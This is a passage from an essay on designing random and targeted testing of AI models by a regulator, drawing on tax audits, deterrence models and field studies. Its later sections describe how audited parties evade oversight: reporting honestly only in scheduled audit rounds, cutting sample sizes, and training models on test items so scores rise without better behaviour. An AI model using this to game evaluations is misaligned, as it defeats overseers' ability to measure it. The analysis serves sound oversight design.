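In the table, greedy selection found $2.1 million more than the higher-earning version of adaptive bin sampling, an advantage of about 5%. That might lead an agency that cares mainly about finding violations to stop drawing at random, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so the true difference could be smaller or nonexistent.

The greedy method also benefited a lot from chance. It was trained on 600 random audits before its first selection, and the results of 600 more arrived before its second. Tax returns are also hard to predict, and more than a third of the greedy audits found nothing, so the method kept selecting returns unlike those it was meant to find. Henderson and colleagues warn that this accidental variety may not be enough in a larger population.

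I would expect it to be even less help with behavior families.

An algorithm choosing which tax returns to audit gets thousands of new ones every year, but a regulator chooses among the same 40 behavior families in every round, so without random tests a family with a low score would stay untested. If the regulator tests ten models a year and uses one slot per model for a random pick from the 37 lowest-ranked families, each of those families would have about a 24% chance of being tested at least once that year. That is slow, but it gives the regulator some chance to correct a badly wrong score.

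The greedy method did much worse at measurement, with estimates off by 16.4% on average. Auditors detected about $145 billion a year in underreported individual income tax for 2014 to 2016, and a 16.4% error in that figure would be about $24 billion.

Adaptive bin sampling also has a weakness, because an unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any one year. The root mean squared error, which combines bias and spread, was 21.5 for the greedy method, 26.8 and 34.2 for the two versions of adaptive bin sampling, and 10.5 for the 10% mixture. An official who needed the most accurate estimate for a single year would have done best with the mixture and its prediction model.

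One argument for unbiased estimates is that their errors can shrink when averaged over several years. If the errors were independent from year to year, averaging seven years would cut a spread of 24.5 to about 9, while the greedy method's bias of 16 would remain. The mixture would still do better on these figures. But the team could measure the mixture's bias only because they knew the true answer, which an agency would not. Henderson and colleagues therefore consider estimates with no guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public purposes. An AI regulator has even more reason for caution, because it has no prediction model trained on thousands of cases and would have to rely on the same expert judgments it was trying to check.

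However, prediction models can be trained on targeted audits as well as random ones. Models trained only on the random audits found $1.3 million to $6.2 million less tax than models trained on both. A regulator should update its scores with all its results, and record how it selected each test.

Favoring families the regulator is unsure about, instead of drawing at random, may not uncover more problems. The team tried a version of this by adding a bonus for uncertain predictions. This method audited more high-income taxpayers than the greedy method did but found no more tax, so uncertainty was a poor sign that an audit would find more. The model's errors were largest for those taxpayers, perhaps because the data contained few of them or because audits of them are less reliable.

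### The burden on people who did nothing wrong

About 47% of the research audits of 2014 tax returns led to no change, so roughly 6,800 taxpayers went through a nearly line-by-line audit for the sake of the IRS's statistics. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2026 Purple Book* (2025), from the independent office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, calls them "guinea pigs". They may have to pay a tax professional, spend days gathering documents, and live with the stress.

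This objection has ended random audits before. At a congressional hearing in 1995, witnesses complained about the program's predecessor, the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program. A House committee proposed a tax credit of up to $3,000 for those audited. Congress did not adopt the credit, and the IRS came under pressure to stop the audits instead. When the audits ended, the IRS had no new data for its selection formulas. The National Taxpayer Advocate thinks the older formulas probably led to audits of more compliant taxpayers and brought in less money, but gives no figures.

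The IRS restarted random audits about a decade later, hoping to make them less intrusive, but had limited success. According to Laffie's *National Research Program*, in the first phase it sent nearly 90% of 46,007 cases to face-to-face audits and accepted only 5.5% as accurate without one.

The Advocate would keep the program but wants Congress to compensate people whose research audits find nothing. It also wants Congress to consider waiving the tax, interest and penalties when an audit does find something, except in cases of fraud. People might be more open with auditors if they had nothing to lose. This seems a fair answer to the objection, since the whole tax system benefits from the data while a few thousand people bear the burden.

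Adaptive bin sampling would also reduce the burden by lowering the number of audits that end in no change. Out of 600 audits, about 319 ended in no change under purely random selection, about 226 under the revenue-oriented version of adaptive bin sampling, and about 219 under greedy selection. On those figures, adaptive bin sampling gives an unbiased estimate with about seven more no-change audits a year than greedy selection.

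Fairness is less of a problem for an AI regulator, which can examine every major developer so that no unlucky minority bears the burden for everyone else. A clean result also benefits the developer, which may be able to show it to customers.

The share of the regulator's budget that random testing uses is a bigger concern. The IRS audited more than a million returns in 2017, according to the personal-finance site Money, so 14,000 research audits would have been little more than 1% of the total, though a larger share of the work because each one takes longer. For a regulator with four slots for a model, the smallest possible random sample is one slot, or a quarter of its budget for that model.

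Waiving penalties would also transfer poorly to AI testing, because random tests without penalties would give developers little reason to fix dangerous behaviors in advance. Developers might cooperate more if the findings brought no fine, but they would still have to fix any dangerous behavior the tests found.

### Weighting results for behavior families

Suppose a regulator has one slot and three families in its eligible pool, the set it may draw from. It suspects cybersecurity most, so it gives that family a selection probability of 0.5, deception 0.3, and flattery 0.2. Cybersecurity and deception contain violations and flattery does not, but the regulator doesn't know this. We assume for now that a test always finds a violation if there is one.

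| Family drawn | p | Violation? | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 0.5 | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Deception | 0.3 | Yes | 3 | 3.33 |
| Flattery | 0.2 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Average over many draws | | | 2.4 | 2 |

The unweighted estimate assumes that all three families are like the one the regulator tested. It averages 2.4, which is too high because the regulator tends to draw the families with violations. The weighted estimate divides the result by p and averages 2, the true number. But the regulator gets only one draw per round, and that draw can still give an estimate of 0 or 3.33.

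The calculation must use the probabilities that the regulator actually used. If a manager vetoes a draw because the test would be inconvenient, the actual p differs from the recorded one, and the weights are wrong. A family with p = 0 is left out of the estimate, however dangerous it is.

Weighting also doesn't correct for violations that the test misses. IRS auditors miss violations too, so the agency applies a statistical adjustment that raises its estimate of underreported individual income tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. GAO found that the IRS had not analyzed why its auditors were missing so much. A regulator could divide each result by p × d instead of p, but then any error in the detection power d would carry directly into the estimate.

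### Why 40 families give a noisy estimate

Suppose that 10 of the full set of 40 families contain violations. The regulator draws four families with equal probability, so p is 0.1 and each one it finds with violations counts as ten. Its estimate can only be 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. It has a 30% chance of estimating zero and a 26% chance of estimating at least 20, double the true number.

The standard deviation of this estimate is 8.3 families, or about 21 percentage points. If a quarter of all tax returns contained errors, a simple random sample of 14,357 returns would estimate that share with a standard deviation of about 0.36 points. The regulator's estimate is nearly 60 times as uncertain, almost entirely because it uses four observations instead of thousands.

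Federal guidelines from 2018 asked agencies to estimate their rate of improper payments to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. Henderson and colleagues calculated that this would take a random sample of about 975 of the 11,282 returns in their pool, or 9%. For a pool of 40 families, the same formula gives a sample of 39, so a regulator that wanted that precision might as well test all of them.

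The problem gets worse when the regulator wants to estimate total harm, because the families are so unlike one another. If a family would do harm y, it adds about

y² × (1 − p) ÷ p

to the variance of the estimate, before a correction for the fact that drawing one family makes drawing another less likely. Large harms with small selection probabilities dominate this sum. Suppose that help with biological weapons would do 1,000 units of harm, and that nine other families contain violations worth 20 units each, for a total of 1,180. With four equal draws, the estimate is at least 10,000 whenever the regulator happens to draw biological weapons, and at most 800 whenever it doesn't. It is right on average and never close.

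The regulator can fix much of this by borrowing from adaptive bin sampling. If it always tests biological weapons, that family has p = 1 and adds nothing to the variance. It can then draw the other three families at random from the remaining 39. In this example, the standard deviation falls from about 3,000 to about 185. Biological weapons has the most potential harm, and the risk score would probably rank it first too, so here always testing it helps the regulator both find violations and measure them.

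The 80% share from the tax experiment carries over less well, because the other 20% of that budget still paid for 120 random audits. For a regulator with four slots, a similar split would mean three chosen families and one random one, and a violation in the random family would count as 37 violations. This would be a reasonable way to check the scores, but it could not usefully measure any one model.

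Combining results from several models makes the estimate more precise. If the regulator drew all four slots at random for each of ten models, the standard deviation of the average number of violations per model would fall from 8.3 to about 2.6. That might be enough to notice a large change from one year to the next, but it would not show which model was responsible.

### Drawing scenarios within a family

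Random selection is much more useful within a family, where a regulator can have thousands of observations. A scenario is a situation the auditor places the model in, such as a customer asking for a refund that company policy forbids. Most of a slot's 50 expert-hours go into designing scenarios and deciding how to score them, so running hundreds of them often uses little more of the budget.

Suppose the auditor builds a bank of 10,000 scenarios that test for deception, 9,000 with routine stakes and 1,000 with high stakes. The auditor draws 200 of each at random, so that the rarer, more serious cases get plenty of testing. The model deceives the user in 2 of the 200 sampled routine scenarios and 20 of the 200 high-stakes ones.

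| Scenarios | In the bank | Drawn | p | Deceptions found | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 200 | 1/45 | 2 | 90 |
| High-stakes | 1,000 | 200 | 1/5 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | | 22 | 190 |

The raw failure rate is 22 out of 400, or 5.5%. The weighted rate is 190 out of 10,000, or 1.9%, with a margin of error of roughly 1.3 percentage points. The raw rate is higher because the auditor deliberately drew more of the cases that tend to go wrong, which also explains the gap between $5,024 and $1,218 in the IRS data. The regulator should also publish the 10% rate for high-stakes scenarios, since an overall average could hide it.

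If the auditor had picked the 400 scenarios by hand, it could have reported a failure rate for those 400 but not for the whole bank. An auditor can still add hand-picked scenarios to look for faults, as long as it tests all of them and keeps them out of the weighted sample.

Measuring the deception rate to within a point or two gives the regulator no information about the 36 families it did not test, so running more deception scenarios will not reduce the uncertainty about the whole model. A short automated test of every family would reduce it, but only for behaviors that such a test can measure well.

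The bank is also only a stand-in for real use. If it contains no scenarios in which a model works unsupervised for several days, a random draw will never include one. And scenarios are often variations on a few templates, with the names and details changed. Suppose the 400 scenarios come from 20 templates, 20 from each, and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.5. The standard formula for the effective sample size is

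400 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 38.

The auditor would learn about as much from its 400 scenarios as from 38 independent ones. It would do better to spend its expert-hours writing more templates than to run more variations of existing ones.

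## When testing deters, and what the field evidence shows

A random sample measures the violations a developer has left in its model. The prospect of a test can also reduce the number of violations, by an amount that depends partly on what the regulator announces in advance.

### Police on a long road

The simplest model of this effect is about speeding. In *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2004) showed that when there are few police, they can do better by telling drivers where they are waiting than by keeping it secret, even though drivers who know the locations will slow down only there.

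Suppose a road has Z miles and G police officers, each of whom can patrol one mile. A driver gains V by speeding along a mile and pays a fine K if an officer is there. If the officers place themselves at random, the chance of meeting one on any given mile is G/Z, so speeding along it costs K × G ÷ Z on average. The driver speeds if

K × G ÷ Z < V.

Lazear assumes that drivers know the fine and the odds of being caught, but not where the patrols are. Every mile is alike, so a driver who speeds on one mile speeds on all, and the patrols stop either all of the speeding or none of it.

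If the police announce their locations instead, a driver who speeds past an officer is certain to be fined. As long as K is larger than V, drivers obey the limit on the G patrolled miles and speed on the rest. This result is poor, but it is better than secrecy when secret patrols would deter nobody.

Now replace the miles with our regulator's 40 behavior families. Suppose that neglecting a family saves the developer $2 million, that a violation costs it $15 million if a test finds one, and, for now, that tests never miss. The threshold is

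G = V × Z ÷ K = 2 × 40 ÷ 15 ≈ 5.33.

With eight secret tests, each family has a 20% chance of selection and an expected penalty of $3 million, so the developer does the work on all 40. With four, the expected penalty falls to $1.5 million and the developer does the work on none, because neglecting all 40 saves $80 million and incurs four penalties totaling $60 million. If the four tests were announced, the developer would at least do the work on those four families.

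The weaker program would look better in the regulator's records, because eight secret tests find no violations, while four find four violations every time and bring in $60 million. Lazear describes the same conflict for a tax authority. When it has too few auditors to deter cheating, it collects more money by keeping its audit plans secret than by announcing them, even though everyone cheats.

K is the developer's total loss from a finding, including any fine, a delayed release and lost customers. The law determines how much of this loss a regulator can impose. In Lazear's tax example, K includes repaying the tax, so it is always larger than V. If a regulator could only order the developer to do the work it had skipped, K would roughly equal V, and testing would deter neglect only if the developer were certain to be tested.

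### Publishing a pool

Lazear also considers a middle course, in which the authority names part of the road and patrols it at random. Over the July 4 weekend in 2004, the California Highway Patrol announced that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80. Teachers do something similar when they tell students which chapters an exam will cover.

A regulator can do this by publishing an eligible pool of N families and secretly drawing its tests from that pool. Each family in the pool then has selection probability G/N, and the developer does the work if K × G ÷ N is more than V. Four tests carry $60 million in penalties, so with a pool of 30 and savings of $2 million per family, the developer would break even and might or might not do the work. With a pool of 29, the expected penalty is about $2.07 million per family, so the four tests deter neglect in those 29 families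 but not in the other 11.

| Test slots | Families protected if the regulator announces the exact tests | Families protected by secret tests drawn from all 40 | Families protected by secret tests drawn from the best pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 29 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 37 |
| 6 | 6 | 40 | 40 |
| 8 | 8 | 40 | 40 |

It is safer to stop short of the break-even point, where people neither gain nor lose by lying. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an authority that checks claims for benefits or credit, and assumes that people at the break-even point will do whatever is worst for the authority. There may then be no best policy, because the authority can always move closer to that point but must never reach it.

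A pool of 29 leaves far too little margin for real use. If neglect saves the developer $2.1 million instead of $2 million, or if the tests catch only 90% of violations, the pool deters nothing. A pool of 20 has an expected penalty of $3 million per family, so it would deter despite a 50% error in V, or with tests that catch only 70% of violations.

The regulator will not know V very well, and V will differ between families. Suppose V is equally likely to be any value from $1 million to $3 million, and the regulator cannot tell which families are expensive. A pool of 20 would still protect all 20. A pool of 29 would protect about 15 on average, and drawing from all 40 would protect 10. Uncertainty about the developer's costs is therefore a reason to publish a smaller pool than the simple formula gives.

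Lazear gives a similar example for students. An exam has 10 questions drawn from 100 items, and a student loses 0.5 for each question they cannot answer. The effort of learning an item, measured on the same scale, ranges from 0 to 1. If most items are hard to learn, the average student learns 2.5 items when the questions are announced and 0.25 when they are kept secret. If most are easy, the average student learns 7.5 items when the questions are announced and 9.75 when they are secret. In the published version, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), Lazear concludes that incentives should be concentrated where people find it hard to act.

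### The families outside the pool

The pool conflicts with coverage because the 11 excluded families have no chance of selection. The regulator therefore cannot estimate how many violations the whole model contains, and the developer knows that nobody will test those families.

Neglect could even get worse in the 11 families outside the pool, since a developer may move safety staff off them to protect the 29 inside it. Lazear rules out this kind of tradeoff by assuming that the effort needed to learn one item does not depend on what else a student has learned. He admits that this is unrealistic, since people can only absorb so much at once.

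A small chance of selection outside the pool solves part of the problem. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, criticize Lazear's scheme for fixing this chance at zero, which is usually not the best choice when people differ in how much they gain from breaking the law. They find that police who want to minimize crime generally need at most two levels of monitoring, and the lower one can be above zero.

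Our regulator could give every family some chance of being tested and lose deterrence for only one of them. It would drop that family from the pool, leaving 28, and in 22% of rounds use one of its four slots on a family outside the pool. Each family in the pool would then have a 13.5% chance of selection, which is still just enough to deter, and each of the other 12 would have about a 1.8% chance.

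The estimate would be very noisy, however. A result with a selection probability of 1.8% counts about 55 times, so a single violation outside the pool would produce an estimate of about 55 bad families, though the model has only 40. If the regulator always used one slot outside the pool, it could protect 22 families with the other three, and a violation in one of the remaining 18 would count 18 times. This would make the estimate less noisy but leave another six families unprotected.

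The regulator must also test only within the pool it announced. If the pool deters every violation inside it, all remaining violations lie outside, and an auditor who wants to find something will be tempted to test there. A developer that expects this will no longer be deterred from violations inside the pool. The announcement would be more believable if staff could not override the draw that selects what to test.

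### Families that need different amounts of testing

Real families differ in what neglect saves the developer (V) and in how easily a test finds a violation (d), so the regulator has to meet the condition for deterrence separately for each one. For family i, that means

p_i ≥ V_i ÷ (d_i × K).

The selection probabilities must still add up to no more than G, and none can be larger than 1.

Take a regulator with one slot, a penalty of $15 million, and four families. The savings are invented, as are the detection powers.

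| Family | Saving from neglect, V | Detection power, d | Selection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | $1.8 million | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Deceiving users | $3 million | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Deleting files without permission | $1.35 million | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Hiding sabotage in code | $4.5 million | 0.2 | 1.50 |

An equal draw gives each family a 0.25 probability of being tested, which deters neglect of biological weapons and file deletion but not of deception. Giving each of these three only the probability it needs deters neglect in all three and uses 0.70 of the slot. The regulator can use the remaining 0.30 on hidden sabotage to look for violations and preserve coverage, but this cannot deter neglect. Even testing for hidden sabotage every time would not deter neglect until detection power reached 0.3.

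This formula pulls against the risk score. When detection power halves, the score halves too, but the selection probability needed for deterrence doubles.

Suppose instead that the families' thresholds add up to 6 and the regulator has only 4 slots. Cutting every probability by a third would put all the families below their thresholds and deter nothing. It is better to test some families at their full thresholds, starting with those where a given amount of probability prevents the most harm, and leave the rest untested.

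### Audit games

Computer scientists have studied a related problem. In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) imagine a hospital that wants to stop an employee from snooping in patients' records. The hospital can inspect one of several targets, and it chooses the probability of inspecting each one and the size of the punishment. The employee knows both and attacks whichever target benefits them most. Blocki and colleagues compare this openness with cryptography, where a good method should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works.

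Heavy penalties also harm the hospital by creating a fearful workplace. An AI regulator might face a similar problem if large fines made developers less willing to volunteer information.

The hospital's best plan is to inspect each target the employee does not attack only as much as needed to make it no more attractive than the one they do attack. Some targets need no inspection. Suppose a violation at three targets is worth 6, 3 and 1 to the employee, and the penalty for getting caught is 6. The hospital should inspect the first target 75% of the time and the second 25%, so that the employee can expect to gain 1.5 from either. The third is worth only 1, so the hospital does not need to inspect it.

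Applying that reasoning to a developer would be dangerous. The third target is safe only because the employee attacks just one target and has a better option. A developer can neglect all 40 families at once, so a family that nobody tests stays exposed even if the developer saves very little by neglecting it.

*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the audit game to several inspectors, each able to check only some of the targets. This is more like AI testing, where someone who can test for biological weapons may know little about cyberattacks. If only one team can test a group of families, and it can run one test per round, the selection probabilities in that group add up to at most 1, however large the total budget is. Three cybersecurity families that each needed a probability of 0.4 would require a total of 1.2, which is more than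 that team could provide, even if the regulator had slots to spare elsewhere.

The 2014 model also allows a different punishment for each target. A $45 million penalty for hidden sabotage would lower the required selection probability in the table above from 1.5 to 0.5. A higher penalty can therefore compensate for a weak test, as long as the test finds something often enough for the developer to take the threat seriously.

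Das and colleagues found that, in a model with many claimants, an authority gains nothing by adjusting its audit probabilities after it sees the pattern of claims. But that result assumes, among other things, that no single claimant is big enough to change the pattern, so it offers little guidance for a regulator that deals with a handful of large developers.

### Crackdowns on Belgian roads

Economists separate two effects of enforcement. General deterrence is the effect of possible audits on everyone who might face one, and specific deterrence is the effect of an audit on the audited person's later behavior. Lazear's model concerns general deterrence, but much of the best field evidence concerns specific deterrence, partly because researchers can easily compare people who were audited with people who were not.

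Eeckhout and colleagues studied the first kind. They start with an imaginary town of 100 people, half of whom would never commit a crime and half of whom would unless they were certain of being caught. The police can check 50 people. If they check at random, everyone has a 50% chance of being checked, and all 50 crime-prone people commit crimes. If the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, who are half the town, only the 25 crime-prone people with blue eyes commit crimes. This works only if people can't change groups.

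They then studied speeding in the Belgian province of East Flanders between 2000 and 2003, using records covering 6.5 million cars. The police announced six-hour periods when they would use radar on a particular stretch of highway, but hid the machine and did not say which direction it would face. The police also ran some unannounced checks. They planned the schedule at least a month ahead and rotated it fairly mechanically, so the announcements were close to random, although this was not a controlled experiment.

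| Highway | Estimated chance of a radar check, no announcement | Estimated chance of a radar check, announcement | Fall in speeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A10 | 0.8% | 20% | 5–16% |
| A14 | 1.7% | 24% | 8–19% |

The ranges reflect different statistical adjustments. On a third, shorter highway, speeding fell by between 2% and 9%. Speeding did not fall on roads the police had not named, which fits Lazear's prediction that an announcement deters violations only where it applies.

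The size of the effect fits his simplest model much less well. The chance of a check rose more than tenfold, yet at least four-fifths of the speeding continued. Only about 3% to 5% of drivers had been speeding fast enough for a ticket before, so those who kept speeding may have been unusually hard to deter, and some may not have heard the announcement. A developer would probably follow a regulator's announcements more closely than a motorist follows traffic news. Still, the Belgian figures are a good reason not to expect developers to switch suddenly from total neglect to total compliance at 5.33 tests.

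### Tax audits and later tax returns

*Unwilling or unable to cheat* (Kleven and colleagues, 2011) describes a Danish experiment that covered both kinds of deterrence. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 people and deliberately did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Of the evidence here, the letters come closest to Lazear's model, because they changed the threat before any new audit took place.

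Both the audits and the letters raised self-reported income. Neither affected income that a third party, such as an employer, had already reported to the authority, where there was almost no evasion to deter. The threat of an audit worked where the authority had to rely on the taxpayer's own report, and an AI regulator nearly always has to rely on the developer in the same way.

American evidence shows that the type of audit also matters. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) followed about 380,000 self-employed taxpayers. For the 2014 tax year, the IRS audited more than 3,000 of them face to face and almost 14,000 by mail, in what are called correspondence audits. About 360,000 had no audit.

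The IRS had chosen the audited taxpayers because they looked risky, so comparing them directly with unaudited taxpayers would be misleading. Beer and colleagues reweighted the unaudited group to match the audited one on more than 200 variables, including the IRS's own risk score, then compared how much each group's reported tax changed over time. They also separated audits that began before the taxpayer filed the next year's return from those that began afterward.

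| Type of audit | When it began | Change in tax reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face | Before the next return | +42% (about $2,500), averaged over two years |
| Face-to-face | After the next return | +21% (about $1,600) |
| Correspondence | Before the next return | −3% ($71) in the first year, −6% ($127) in the second |
| Correspondence | After the next return | +26% ($1,294) in the first year |

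The pattern was similar for the four previous tax years. Matching cannot rule out every hidden difference between the groups, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomized experiment. But it comes from targeted audits, the kind a regulator would mostly run.

The early correspondence audits are worrying because people reported less tax after them than they otherwise would have. Taxpayers may have learned how little the IRS could see. About 40% of recipients never answer the audit letters, and in an earlier survey, most people who had been through a correspondence audit said they had not been audited. Older research also found that some people comply less after an audit that fails to catch them. But the later correspondence audits used the same impersonal method and had a strong positive effect, so superficial auditing cannot be the whole explanation. Beer and colleagues found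 that differences in the tax issues the two groups faced did not explain the contrast either.

Cost also complicates the choice. A face-to-face audit costs the IRS $6,418 on average, and a correspondence audit costs $564. Per dollar spent, a late correspondence audit raised the next year's reported tax by about $2.30, while an early face-to-face audit raised reported tax by about $0.40 a year. These figures exclude the tax recovered by the audit itself and use average costs for all individual audits. Even so, a cheap test can deter well for its cost, though the same kind of test can do slight harm at another time.

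An AI regulator should therefore be careful with quick tests that often miss violations. A developer that knows about a violation and sees the auditor miss it learns that d is lower than it thought. It may then do less work on the next model, even though the chance of a test has not changed.

### Harm that nobody intended

One could object that fines can't deter harmful model behavior because the developer never decided on it. People who speed or hide income know what they are doing, but a developer rarely wants its model to deceive users or delete their files, and it may not know that the model does so.

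Workplace accidents raise the same difficulty, because employers do not plan for their workers to get hurt. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections hurt sales, employment or a firm's chances of staying in business.

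So inspections can reduce harm that nobody intended. The study does not show that fear of fines was responsible, since an inspector may also point out hazards that the employer had missed. It also measures only specific deterrence, because the comparison firms knew that an inspector might come too, and any effect of that threat would have reduced injuries in both groups. The food-safety figures from Chicago and the FDA cannot fill this gap, because they have no comparison group to show whether inspections made food businesses more careful.

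The better reply to the objection is that a developer does choose how much care to take. It decides how many people work on deception, how long to search for failures, and whether to delay a release when it finds one. Suppose that a violation occurs with probability r₁ if the developer neglects a family and r₀ if it takes care, and that care costs V. Neglect leads to an expected penalty of p × d × K × r₁, and care to p × d × K × r₀ plus the cost V. The developer takes care if

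p × d × K × (r₁ − r₀) ≥ V.

The calculations so far assumed that neglect always causes a violation and care always prevents one, so r₁ − r₀ was 1. If care instead reduces the chance of a violation from 70% to 30%, the difference is 0.4, and the largest pool that four tests can protect drops from 29 families to 11. Secret testing of all 40 families would need 14 slots instead of 6.

If care makes no difference, as in the cybersecurity example at the start, no fine can encourage it. The objection is right about such cases, except that the developer can still choose not to release the model, or to release it with fewer abilities. But then V is the profit from the release, which could be far larger than the penalty.

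Fining the result also punishes careful developers. With a pool of 11 families and a 30% chance of a violation in each, a developer that took every precaution would still expect to pay 4 × 0.3 × $15 million, or $18 million. The regulator could avoid this by waiving the fine when the developer can show that it took proper care. Neglect would then cost p × d × K × r₁ and care only V, so the condition becomes

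p × d × K × r₁ ≥ V.

With the same numbers, four tests could now protect 20 families instead of 11. The waiver improves deterrence because it widens the gap between a careful developer and a careless one. The developer would still have to fix the violation, whatever its cause.

This only works if the regulator can recognize care. Lazear similarly distinguishes judging teachers by test scores from sending the principal to watch a lesson. His model works for either, and the choice depends on which is cheaper to measure accurately. A regulator could check how many failure cases the developer investigated, what it changed in response, and who approved the release. But a developer can produce impressive paperwork without doing much safety work, and if the regulator granted the waiver on paperwork alone, the easiest way to avoid a fine would be to write more of it.

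## What developers can predict, and what regulators should publish

Drawing four tests from a published pool of 29 families deters neglect only if developers can't tell which four are coming. If they can, they can work on those four and ignore the other 25, along with the 11 outside the pool. A developer might learn the draw from a leak, or work it out from a fixed schedule, the tests of its earlier models, or a regulator that publishes too much.

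### A firm that knows the schedule

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated a firm that repeatedly reports to a regulator. They based the simulation on the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large online platforms to publish figures on how they moderate content. The simulation has 12 rounds, representing six years of half-yearly reports. Some measure of fairness has a true value between 0 and 1, which drifts slightly at random from round to round. In each round, the firm reports a value and decides whether to base it on 100 cases or 1,000.

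If the auditor checks that round, it learns the true value. It flags the report if the two values differ by more than

1.96 × √(m × (1 − m) ÷ n),

where m is the reported value and n is the number of cases. This is the usual 95% margin of error. When m is 0.5, the margin is 0.031 with 1,000 cases and 0.098 with 100, so a firm can get away with a bigger lie by using a smaller sample.

The firm follows one of five strategies:

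- Delay: it reports the value from two rounds earlier.
- Drift: it adds 0.05 to the true value every time.
- Cherry-pick: it draws five noisy estimates and reports the highest.
- Attrition: when the true value is below 0.40, it cuts the sample to 100 cases and adds 0.05.
- Off-audit drift: it looks up the audit schedule, reports honestly in the rounds that the auditor will check, and adds 0.05 in all the others.

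The auditor commits to one of five policies before the game starts. Burnat and Davidson measured harm as the size of the lie times the number of cases, added up over the unaudited rounds. A lie of 0.05 about 1,000 cases therefore adds 50 units of harm per unaudited round.

| Audit policy | Drift: round of first detection | Drift: harm | Off-audit drift: detected? | Off-audit drift: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
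| One audit, in round 6 | 6 | 550 | Never | 550 |
| Every third round | 3 | 400 | Never | 400 |
| Four random rounds, known to the firm | 2.3 on average | 400 | Never | 400 |
| Every third round, and flag any sample under 500 | 3 | 400 | Never | 400 |
| Rounds 5 and 9, then every round after a suspicious result | 5 | 200 | Never | 500 |

The firm that knows the schedule escapes detection under all five policies. Burnat and Davidson built this result into the firm's strategy, because it is honest in every audited round. The harm figures are more informative. The policy in the last row does best against a firm that always lies and second worst against one that knows the schedule. It starts with only two planned audits and adds more only after finding something, which never happens with a firm that knows the schedule.

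Only the policy with a minimum sample size catches attrition. Attrition also makes the firm's record look better. When the auditor checks every third round, the harm among people counted in the unaudited reports falls from 400 units under plain drift to 39, but people the firm has left out of its reports suffer another 534. An AI developer could do something similar by limiting how many queries an auditor may send. A minimum sample size would prevent this, though in Burnat and Davidson's setting it would also flag honest firms that have few cases to report.

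The result depends on what the firm knows, and Burnat and Davidson describe three cases. In the first, the firm knows which rounds the auditor will check. In the second, it knows the odds of a check but not which rounds will be drawn. In the third, the auditor keeps both secret and can adapt. All of their simulations used the first case. Even when audits were "random", the firm could see the schedule from the start. They expect that off-audit drift would no longer be guaranteed to escape detection if the draw were private, but they did not simulate this.

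Counting gives part of the answer. Suppose the auditor secretly draws 4 of the 12 rounds to audit, and an audit always catches a lie that shifts the result for 1,000 cases by 0.05.

| Rounds in which the firm lies | Chance that no audit catches it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

The firm could lie in eight rounds at no risk if the audit schedule were public. If the same number of audits were drawn in secret, a firm that lied in eight rounds would almost certainly be caught, though one that lied only once would probably still escape.

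Real polluters seem to respond to schedules too. Many American air-quality monitors used to measure fine particles only once every six days, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to compare the air in monitored areas on monitored and unmonitored days. The air was worse on unmonitored days, by less than 2% on average, but by more when an area was at greater risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that some local governments were helping to reduce pollution on the days it was measured.

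Zou could find this gap only because satellites also passed over on the other five days. An AI regulator would likewise need a second source of evidence, such as incident reports or tests it runs through ordinary customer accounts.

### Training for the test

A test can lose its value even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic on older Claude models. One test measured how often a model misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training the model on similar dilemmas improved its score on that test, but not its results on separate audits.

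Other kinds of training worked better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on the test fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. These were one company's experiments on its own older models, so other models might respond differently. But one of the company's methods mostly improved the test score rather than the behavior, even though the company wasn't trying to fool a regulator.

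A regulator that publishes its standard lets developers train their models to meet it, which is what the regulator wants. If it also publishes the test cases, developers can train on those, and scores may then rise without much improvement in behavior.

A regulator can check for narrow training by mixing old scenarios with new ones. Suppose the auditor gives the next model 200 deception scenarios the developer has already seen and 200 new ones of similar difficulty. If the model deceives the user in 4 of the old scenarios and 20 of the new ones, the failure rates are 2% and 10%. If the scenarios are independent, a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. The regulator should then rely on the 10% figure and stop using the old scenarios.

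### Seven things to publish or hide

A regulator can decide separately whether to publish each of the seven layers of a test, though people debating transparency often treat the test as a single thing to reveal or keep secret.

| Layer | Example | What a developer could do with it | When to publish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model must not lie to users about what it has done | Train the model to meet it | Before testing |
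| Eligible pool | The 29 families that may come up | Work on those and neglect the rest | Before testing |
| Selection probabilities | With a pool of 28 families, 13.5% for each one inside it and 1.8% for each of the 12 outside | Calculate where neglect pays | Usually before testing |
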